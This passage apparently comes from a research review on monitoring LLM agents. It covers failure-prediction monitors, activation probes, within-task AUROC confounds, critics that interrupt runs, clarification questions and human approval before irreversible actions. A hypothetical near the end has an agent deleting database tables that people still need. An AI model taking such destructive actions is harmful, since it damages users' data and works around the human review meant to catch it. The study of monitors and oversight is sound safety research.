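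The share w shrinks as a benchmark grows. If one model attempts every task equally often, w is at most 1 divided by the number of tasks. For 500 coding tasks with ten attempts each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that w was 0.068%, and it was even smaller in their other main datasets. More than 99.93% of the pairs therefore came from different tasks or different models. If a monitor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1.0 and its ranking of the other pairs stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003.

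A monitor that detects failing runs and one that predicts failure only from the task would both rank runs of different tasks well. A high pooled AUROC therefore cannot distinguish between them.

### Predictors that ignore the run

The researchers used four public collections of runs with repeated attempts. Only model-task pairs with both a success and a failure can contribute to within-task AUROC.

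| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Model-task pairs with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models, 8B to 405B | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10,000 | 500 | 40.6% and 34.8% |

LiveClawBench covers ten domains, and the other three collections consist of coding tasks. The last of these three comes from Silva and colleagues' study of probes for the state of the code.

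The main control is a *difficulty oracle*, which scores each run by the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at the task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. These values match or exceed the best published results for predictors that read the run, but the oracle's within-task AUROC is 0.50.

The oracle scores each run by the failure rate of the other attempts at the same task. If one of ten attempts failed, the failed run would score 0 and each successful run 1/9, so the oracle would rank the failed run as the safest. For within-task comparisons, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore use the average over all ten attempts, which gives all ten runs the same score.

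The oracle needs earlier attempts at the same task, so it can't score a new one. Predictors that use only information available before the run do less well. One that uses the bug report and repository name had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that uses only the benchmark's own difficulty label and domain had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.732 to 0.752 for predictors that use the run.

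The run adds some information. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that used the results of other attempts had a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding the record of the whole current run raised it to 0.923, while the record alone gave 0.726.

The pattern may extend beyond coding. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues grouped runs on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench by domain, model and configuration, and the difficulty oracle had a median AUROC of 0.855 across the 18 groups. They did not test any monitors on these runs, so the result shows only that pooled scores there could have the same confound.

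### What the run adds, turn by turn

To measure how well the run itself predicts failure, the researchers trained predictors on its first few turns, using features such as message lengths, error words, repeated actions and the text. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. The table shows the results on SWE-agent.

| Turns read | Runs tested | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
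| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The within-task signal grows as the run goes on. In a fixed set of 63,657 runs, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the growth is not only due to short runs dropping out at later checkpoints.

On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed flat from 2 to 20 turns, between 0.494 and 0.501, although pooled AUROC was 0.660 to 0.672.

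The training method could explain part of this weakness. A predictor trained on runs of many tasks can reduce its error most easily by learning which tasks are hard, so it may overlook weaker signs that a run is failing. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore trained another predictor only on comparisons between attempts at the same task. On SWE-agent, its within-task AUROC was little better, at 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five.

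Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, extended this idea to 147,002 runs, including the same SWE-rebench runs. They cut each run at a fixed number of tokens. By 20,000 tokens, 87.5% of the SWE-rebench runs had run a test and 32.8% had edited code. At that point, a ranker trained on same-task comparisons had a within-task AUROC of 0.50 (interval 0.49 to 0.51) over 38,447 pairs of runs.

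They also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, the small model behind Fail-Fast, on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same task. The fine-tuned model's within-task AUROC was also 0.50 (0.48 to 0.51). This wasn't a full test of Fail-Fast, because the training left out the progress target that Wang and colleagues found helpful. Fail-Fast also never stops a run in its first 20 steps.

The signal appeared late and remained small. On the SWE-rebench runs, a simpler predictor had a within-task AUROC of 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. In the other three settings, which used Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, its within-task AUROC was still at chance after 40,000 tokens.

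The two studies agree about SWE-rebench, but they used the same runs and share an author, so neither independently replicates the other.

### Published monitors under the same test

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also re-tested two predictors from earlier sections. They rebuilt Automata, which scores how unusual an agent's sequence of activities is, from its paper because the original code was not available. Their version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its pooled AUROC was 0.565 and its within-task AUROC was 0.507.

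One analysis used the released features of EarlyEval, which stops benchmark runs once their result seems clear. On SWE-rebench, before the agent had done anything, EarlyEval's AUROC pooled across tasks was as high as 0.72, but its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.50 because all attempts at a task start from the same information. Across 14 variants, the within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and stayed below 0.58 even at the end of the run, when the pooled figure reached 0.77. The within-task AUROC was slightly better on SWE-agent, at 0.50 to 0.57 after five steps.

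The re-test of Automata also found a leak in its published results for partial runs, which used checkpoints at a fraction of each run's final length. A 25% checkpoint falls at step 5 of a 20-step run and at step 20 of an 80-step run, so the number of steps in the prefix reveals how long the run will be. If failed runs tend to be longer, this helps predict the outcome, but a live monitor would not have that information.

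| What the predictor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prefix up to 25% of the final length | 0.630 |
| Prefix with a similar, fixed number of turns | 0.566 |
| Final length of the run and nothing else | 0.614 |

About half of the advantage over guessing disappeared at the fixed checkpoint.

The checkpoints in *Last Step Matters* were also fractions of a run, but stated confidence doesn't include a step count, so it probably leaks less about the run's length than Automata's features do. But Li and colleagues computed each AUROC over all the questions in a benchmark, so the AUROC of about 0.60 halfway through a run may overstate how much confidence reveals about a single attempt.

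### Probes under the same test

Probes might detect signs of failure that text-only predictors miss. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fed the recorded runs of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B back through the models that produced them. They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns and trained linear probes on the last-token activations from several layers.

The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of layer and turn, for Qwen, was significantly above chance after correction for the number of tests, with an AUROC of 0.551. The method worked on control tests, where a feature that encoded the outcome had an AUROC of 1.0, while random noise and shuffled labels gave results near chance.

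Probes on the activations could identify the repository almost perfectly and could also recover the length of the run. A baseline using only the token position, its logarithm and the turn count beat the best probe for Laguna by 0.03 to 0.09 in pooled AUROC, but the baseline's within-task AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

These results contrast with those of Ruan and colleagues, whose probes for two models had AUROCs above 0.8 after a single round of TextCraft. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early results can reflect the difficulty of the task. This is plausible because AUROC compares pairs of failed and successful runs, and with 100 TextCraft tasks at most about 1% of those pairs can come from the same task. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not run their test on TextCraft, WebShop or any of the three small models that Ruan and colleagues used.

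On WebShop, the AUROC of the probe for Qwen3-1.7B rose sharply between the first round and the third, which is harder to explain by task difficulty alone. The agent had read the task before the first round, so the improvement must have come from information in later rounds. That information could have been evidence that the run was going wrong, or that the task was hard, such as search results without a suitable product, which every attempt might find.

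### Reasoning chains

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same confound in models that reason at length before giving one answer. Earlier studies had used hidden activations to predict whether such an answer would be right, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, and in one case after only four tokens. On 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut reached 0.873 without reading the reasoning, using only how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct.

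He then reconstructed the four-token result using public data in which a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 128 maths problems 256 times each. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. He ran the within-problem test on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers. On that test, the same probe's AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed near chance at all ten points he tested, up to token 512.

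A probe trained to predict correctness across many problems may learn features of the problem and miss a weaker signal in the attempt. Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation, which removes most of what identifies the problem, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. A small signal therefore remains, but he ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs a new test.

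When he trained a separate probe for each problem, three of the 22 stood out, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of these, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones. The model had started to answer without reasoning, and this was detectable from the first few tokens. Those three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. The probes found no signal on the hardest problems, which contained many more failures.

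He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, independently reached a similar result with four open-weight models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on the activations 15% of the way through each chain had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.77 across questions, which fell to between 0.49 and 0.62 within questions.

He and colleagues then trained probes on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. These probes had within-question AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.94, much higher than those of most probes trained across questions. But the probes used activations from the last phase of each chain, just before the answer, and the method divides a chain into phases by its total number of steps, which is known only once the chain ends. The result shows that activations can separate good attempts from bad ones, but not that they can do so early enough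 for a warning.

### Stronger models are harder to predict

Failures seem easier to predict for weaker models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.662 between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC of a predictor that read its runs. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. On SWE-agent after ten turns, the AUROC was 0.636 for the 8B Llama model and 0.569 for the 405B one.

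A weak agent may fail in ways that are easy to recognise, such as repeating a broken command, while a strong agent's failed run may look much like its successful ones. The correlation can't establish this, because the models differ in more than capability, including in which tasks count. Within-task AUROC uses only tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so the tasks counted for a strong model are probably harder than those counted for a weak one.

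The per-model figures are also noisy. LiveClawBench has only about 1,000 pairs of a successful and a failed run on the same task, or roughly 60 per model. With so few pairs, random guessing would typically score about 0.07 above or below 0.5, so 0.444 is no evidence that the predictor ranks runs in the wrong order.

If a dataset contains several models, a predictor can also score well by recognising which one is acting. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tested this on 3,492 runs by seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model attempted each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified once. The predictors' inputs excluded the model's name and the issue's text. The table shows AUROCs for runs still going at step 20. Its last two columns compare different models' attempts at the same issue.

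| Score | All pairs | Overall weaker model failed | Overall stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 16 other models that failed the issue | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Overall failure rate of the model | 0.567 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Predictor that reads the last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.678 | 0.415 |

A predictor that detected trouble in the run would score above 0.5 in both of the last columns. This predictor scored below 0.5 when the stronger model had failed, so it had probably learned to recognise the weaker models' behaviour. Using its score alongside the issue's difficulty and the model's identity gave no better ranking than using those two alone.

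These seven models are much stronger than the Llama 3 models, but each made only one attempt per issue, so their runs can't be used to measure within-task AUROC in the strict sense. Assunção also co-wrote the two studies of coding agents described above.

### How far the negative results reach

The evidence against early signals is stronger than the evidence against later ones. On SWE-agent, within-task AUROC was still rising at 20 turns. On the Latent Programming Horizons runs, behavioural features were near chance at first but reached 0.656 on complete runs. Finished work can give a clearer signal. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) scored patches without running them and had an average per-task AUROC of 0.826 on the 400 SWE-bench Verified tasks that some systems solved and others did not. The patches came from many systems, so part of this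 score may come from recognising the stronger ones.

A monitor could therefore wait for the signal, as Fail-Fast does, but the decisive error may already have happened by then. In the Terminal-Bench runs described earlier, that error came at a median of step 7.

The negative result for probes is narrower than the one for text. It covers two open-weight models working on one kind of task for at most ten turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used linear probes, which could miss a signal that depends on a combination of features. Their control with the outcome-encoding feature shows only that the probes can detect a simple signal. The fine-tuned monitor in *Continue or Restart?* was not linear and still found no signal at 20,000 tokens, but its input was only text.

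They also trained their probes on runs of many tasks together. Results on reasoning chains suggest that this matters, because Bulut found more signal after removing the differences between problems before or during training, and so did He and colleagues. None of these agent studies trained an activation probe that way.

Even within its scope, the probe test could not exclude a small effect. For Laguna-XS.2, it used 142 tasks with both successful and failed runs, and the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.019. The test had about an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.554 but would usually have missed one of 0.53. Detecting 0.53 as reliably would take about 460 such tasks. The test would easily have detected a within-task AUROC of 0.8, which would be comparable to the strong early signals in pooled results.

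### Tests still missing

Ruan and colleagues recorded several attempts at each task, so they could compute within-task AUROCs for their existing probes without new runs. An AUROC near 0.8 in the first rounds would show that early failures are detectable in some settings, and one near 0.5 would confirm the explanation based on difficulty.

Another test would be to train linear and non-linear probes on pairs of agent runs from the same task, with checkpoints at fixed turns well beyond the tenth. It should score several models from the same family on the same tasks, so that differences in capability are easier to separate from differences between tasks.

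Neither test would show whether a weak result means that the predictor is poor or that there is nothing to predict. In a pilot with repeated runs of two Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. But those differences could arise too late in a run for any early monitor to detect.

The restarts from saved prefixes suggested in the previous section would also measure how well any monitor could predict the outcome. Suppose researchers save ten prefixes of the same task at step 10. If about half of the restarts succeed from every prefix, the prefixes contain no information about the outcome, and no monitor could have a within-task AUROC above 0.5. If five prefixes lead to success 90% of the time and the other five 10% of the time, a perfect monitor would have an AUROC of 0.90, and a probe that reached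 only 0.51 would be missing a real signal.

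## Does acting on a warning help?

A monitor that detects a failing run is useful only if something can then improve that run's chances. Interrupting an agent may rescue a run that would have failed or derail one that would have succeeded. AUROC does not measure how often either happens.

### When an interruption pays

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without interruptions and compared three rates:

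- p, the failure rate, is the share of runs that fail without interruptions.
- r, the recovery rate, is the share of those failing runs that succeed with interruptions.
- d, the disruption rate, is the share of the successful runs that fail with interruptions.

Interruptions gain p × r and lose (1 − p) × d, so they help if p × r > (1 − p) × d. Adding p × d to both sides gives p × (r + d) > d, and therefore

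p > d/(r + d).

If r and d are equal, interruptions help only when the agent fails more than half the time. If d is three times r, the agent must fail more than 75% of the time.

The researchers tried this in a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, using Qwen-3-8B. The agent failed in about 89% of runs. Interruptions rescued about 12% of the failing runs and disrupted about 56% of the successful ones, so they should help only when the failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent's failure rate was above this threshold, so the researchers expected a gain, which the formula puts at 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. An interruption was almost five times as likely to disrupt a successful run as to rescue a failing one, but there were few successful runs to disrupt.

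The pilot's measured gain was also 4.7 points, but it had to match because the formula only rearranges the pilot's own counts. The test is whether the rates hold on more tasks. In the full set of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94.2% of the time, so the same r and d would give a gain of about 8 points. The measured gains were between 1.1 and 2.8 points, so the pilot predicted the direction of the change but not its size. One reason may be that d depended on very few runs. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs and 16 successes, 9 of them disrupted. If those were the counts, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%.

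Luck also affects both rates. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. If researchers ran it twice without interruptions, half of the failures in the first set would "recover" in the second and half of the successes would be "disrupted". The formula correctly predicts no change here, but a d of 56% does not mean that the interruptions caused all those failures. Repeating the runs without interruptions would show how much of each rate is luck.

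### A live test with a critic

In the main experiment, the interruptions came from a critic, a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on 7,636 steps from runs on HotpotQA and GAIA to predict whether a run would fail. On held-out tasks from those benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.94. The critic could interrupt a live run up to three times, whenever its predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%. Vasudev and colleagues tested two kinds of interruption. In a rollback, the harness undid the last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. With an appended warning, the harness carried out the action and added a message asking the agent to reconsider.

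The table shows average success rates, as percentages.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No critic | Rollback | Appended warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
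| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

The critic never improved results on HotpotQA or GAIA, and it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's GAIA score by more than 30 points. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where the warning did slightly better than rollback. Rollback did at least as well as the warning on HotpotQA and GAIA. Recalibrating the critic's probabilities did not change the overall pattern.

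In every disruption the researchers traced, the critic had interrupted the agent in the first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one run, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted it, so it started a search. The search triggered another interruption, and the agent used up its steps without giving an answer. With MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

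Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to an interruption matters more than the critic's accuracy. But the critic was much less accurate in the live runs than its AUROC of 0.94 suggests. In one set of 100 HotpotQA runs, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 tasks without the critic, but the critic interrupted 78 tasks three or more times, so it must have repeatedly interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that the agent could solve alone. Random interruptions at the same rate gave a 49% success rate, compared with 51% for the critic. The AUROC was calculated by pooling steps from only 21 test tasks, so the critic may have learned mostly which tasks were hard.

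The paper's data also conflict for GLM-4.7 on HotpotQA and GAIA. The combined counts list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would mean a clear gain, but the measured success rates on both benchmarks stayed level or fell. The estimates of r and d for each model are therefore uncertain.

A perfect critic would interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so the disruption rate would be zero and the gain would be the failure rate times the recovery rate (p × r). On HotpotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling at 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points for the same models, but this takes twice the compute and assumes a perfect judge of finished runs.

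Other versions of the experiment did not remove the harm. With Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, the success rate stayed below the 57% that the agent reached alone at all six thresholds tested, from 40% to 90%. Allowing interruptions only after step 5 reduced the loss to 4 points, but a similar rule on ALFWorld eliminated the gain seen there. Replacing the standard warning with a specific explanation written by the agent's own model raised the success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B but lowered it from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1.

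### Stopping runs or choosing tasks

A monitor could also stop a run and use the remaining tokens on another task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded coding runs, mainly from Laguna-XS.2, with ten attempts at each task. At each turn, a policy picked a task, drew one of its recorded attempts at random, and subtracted the tokens that attempt had used from a fixed budget. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible within that budget.

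One policy took tasks in order and stopped runs that the Automata predictor flagged after five turns. A second policy chose tasks by their estimated chance of success per token, without monitoring runs in progress. Its estimates started from another model's results on the same tasks and were updated after each attempt. On 250 held-out tasks, the stopping policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the second policy, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in order without stopping. Combining the two policies solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than the second policy alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

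Choosing tasks well helped most when tokens were scarce. With a budget of 2 million tokens on the recorded runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the policy solved 162 tasks when it chose them by difficulty and 53 when it took them in order. A policy given every task's true success rate solved 173.

The researchers then simulated monitors with different within-task AUROCs to find how accurate one must be to help. With Laguna-XS.2, a monitor needed an AUROC of about 0.84 to help with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, it needed 0.90 to 1.00. On the SWE-rebench runs, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did with 25 million. Real early monitors reached AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, for the reasons given in the previous two sections.

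An example shows why the requirement is so high. Suppose every run uses 100,000 tokens, 20,000 of them by turn 5, and a new attempt at the next-best task succeeds half the time. Stopping at turn 5 saves 80,000 tokens, which would cover 0.8 of a new attempt, or 0.4 expected successes. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if the current run's chance of success is below 40%. If the policy chose this task because it succeeds on it 60% of the time, the warning has to lower that estimate by more than 20 points.

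These results come from replays, and the policies had information that a real user might lack. They were given the average number of tokens each task takes and told when a task had been solved, which in practice requires a reliable test. They also relied on another model's results on the same tasks for their initial estimates. On SWE-rebench, where those results came from weaker models and a different benchmark, the policies solved fewer tasks with them than with no initial estimate (46.1 compared with 52.5 with 2 million tokens).

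### Restarting after a run ends

On web research tasks, Li and colleagues compared intervening during a run with intervening after it had finished. During the run, they used AUQ, described earlier, in which the agent stops to reflect whenever its stated confidence falls below 80%. After the run, if the agent's final confidence was below 90%, it started again with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. It could make up to ten attempts.

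Restarting gave higher accuracy than reflecting for each of two models on each of three benchmarks, with a similar number of steps. Accuracy also rose with each extra attempt allowed.

The timing of the signal helps explain this result. Restarting a flagged run raises accuracy if the new attempt is more likely to succeed than the original. Since 88% of the runs flagged at the end had failed, a new attempt only has to succeed more than 12% of the time. Runs flagged halfway through were almost as likely to succeed as the average run, so restarting them would be little better than letting them continue.

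A stricter cutoff makes the final signal more precise but catches fewer failures. Of the runs that ended with confidence below 80%, 95% had failed, but this cutoff missed more than half of all failures.

Li and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on coding tasks, where an agent that restarts from scratch may lose useful work, as the Fail-Fast study showed.

### What a person can add

A person can tell the agent something it doesn't know, which a critic's warning cannot. This should raise r. It may also lower d, since a correct answer seems less likely than a vague warning to derail a good run. But it takes up the person's time. If asking costs c per run, measured as a share of the value of a completed task, the condition becomes

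p > (d + c)/(r + d).

For example, if r = 40% and d = 5%, the threshold is 11% when asking doesn't reduce a task's value and 22% when it reduces that value by 5%.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer depends on when an agent receives it. They used 84 tasks that each lacked a piece of information, and supplied it at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the number of actions an agent normally needed with full instructions. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 added on one benchmark, MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of real software tools. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

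| What was missing | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

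On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal helped only early on. Gulati and colleagues state that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but on SWE-Bench Pro even the latest answers beat having none by 12 to 25 points. Each result is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so two or three of them can change a figure by 0.1. On a third benchmark, a simulated company, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, so those results are weak evidence about timing.

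The researchers attribute the decline to actions the agent has already taken. If 75% of those actions depended on the missing information and the agent cannot undo them, at most 25% of the answer's original value remains. Code edits are usually easy to undo, which may be why answers kept more of their value on SWE-Bench Pro.

The agents in this test did not have to notice that anything was missing. In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking questions and ran each of three models 100 times on incomplete tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its runs and GPT-5.2 in only 3%, even though GPT-5.2 asked more often. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show what effect the questions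 had.

### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a rule for when an agent must ask the user for clarification. At each step, the agent rated its confidence in its action and its uncertainty about what the user wanted. It had to ask if that uncertainty reached 0.5. The ratings are separate because an agent choosing among many similar products may be unsure which to buy even though the request is clear.

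Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld and tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The two-number method identified incomplete requests better than a single confidence score, but its accuracy varied widely between models. GLM-4.7 correctly judged whether to ask on 72% of the WebShop tasks, while GPT-5.1 did so on 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.1's questions were nearly always justified, but it asked on only about half of the incomplete tasks.

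Better questions did not lead to more completed tasks. The average success rate over five benchmarks was 28.6% when the agent gave a single confidence score and did not keep it in memory, 27.8% when it kept the score, and 27.0% with the two-number method. Matsnev attributes this to the longer prompt, because agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. That is plausible, but each average covers about 2,500 runs, and the 1.6-point difference could be due to chance. Agents also had less to gain from asking questions on three of the benchmarks, which contained no deliberately incomplete tasks.

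Even when agents ask for clarification, their questions may not be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes that models tend to ask safe, generic questions when they have no measure of how much an answer would reduce their uncertainty.

The person's attention is limited too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a test with this limit. Agents work on four purchasing tasks at once, and in each they must choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver by a deadline they aren't given. They can search the documents for the deadline, ask a person who is not always available, or do work that doesn't depend on the deadline, such as calculating each supplier's costs. An agent with other work to do loses less by waiting for an answer, so c depends on what else the agent can do as well as on the person's time.

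### Actions that cannot be undone

The condition p > d/(r + d) counts every failure equally. This is reasonable for trivia questions, but not for an agent that might delete a database that has no backup. Checking such actions can be worthwhile even if it lowers the average success rate.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a table in each of 1,000 runs, and in 20 of them it has chosen a table that somebody still needs. A person reviews every deletion and catches 16 of the 20 mistakes, but the reviews also disrupt 30 runs that would have succeeded. If each review counts as a loss of 5% of a completed task, the total loss from reviewing is 30 + 1,000 × 0.05 = 80 completed tasks. The reviews are therefore worthwhile if losing a table is worse than losing five completed tasks (80/16). If losing a table is as bad as losing 100 completed tasks, the reviews prevent a loss of 1,600 and cause a loss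 of 80.

The check has to come before the action. A restart after the run comes too late, and a rollback works only if the harness can restore the environment, as it could in the benchmarks Vasudev and colleagues used.

A check before an irreversible action also doesn't depend on the weak early signals that limit other monitors. The trigger can be the type of action, such as a deletion or a payment, so nobody has to predict whether the run will fail. In the delivery-date example, a rule requiring approval to delete a test would have interrupted the agent even though it was confident. The reviewer would still need to see that the bug remained, for example by running the program.

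Requiring human approval for certain actions may disrupt fewer runs than a critic does, because an agent whose action is approved continues as planned, whereas a critic's warning pushes it to reconsider even if it was right. The list of actions that need approval should be short, because people who get too many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

The theory of deference in the first section also supports asking for help when mistakes can be permanent, but it doesn't show which actions a language-model agent should check or how much human review would improve them.

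Benchmarks rarely measure the benefit of acting on a warning. Gulati and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so a run could do lasting damage without affecting the score if another attempt worked.

### Testing when deference pays

The most useful experiment would randomise what happens after a warning. Researchers would save the run at that moment, along with its environment, and continue it many times from the same point under each of four conditions:

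- The agent continues without interruption.
- The agent receives a generic warning.
- The agent receives the answer to its question from a person.
- A person approves or rejects its next action.

The uninterrupted copies would show how often the run succeeds without an interruption, so that r and d measure only the interruption's effect. Interrupting some runs at random points, at the same overall rate, would also separate the value of the warning from the value of the help. If help works just as well at random points, a better monitor would add little.

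Experiments should use real people. In those by Gulati and colleagues and by Matsnev, the missing information arrived immediately and was always correct. A real person may be busy, misunderstand the question or give a wrong answer, and each of these changes r, d or c.

Detecting a change in the success rate from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 independent runs in each condition, and more if runs of the same task tend to end the same way. For irreversible actions, researchers should count the harm itself, using simulated payments and databases where mistakes do no real damage. If 1% of runs cause such harm without a check and 0.2% do with one, detecting the difference takes about 1,500 runs in each condition. Researchers would also need to record how many minutes people spent on each run, and to state in advance how many completed tasks they would give up to prevent one harmful action.
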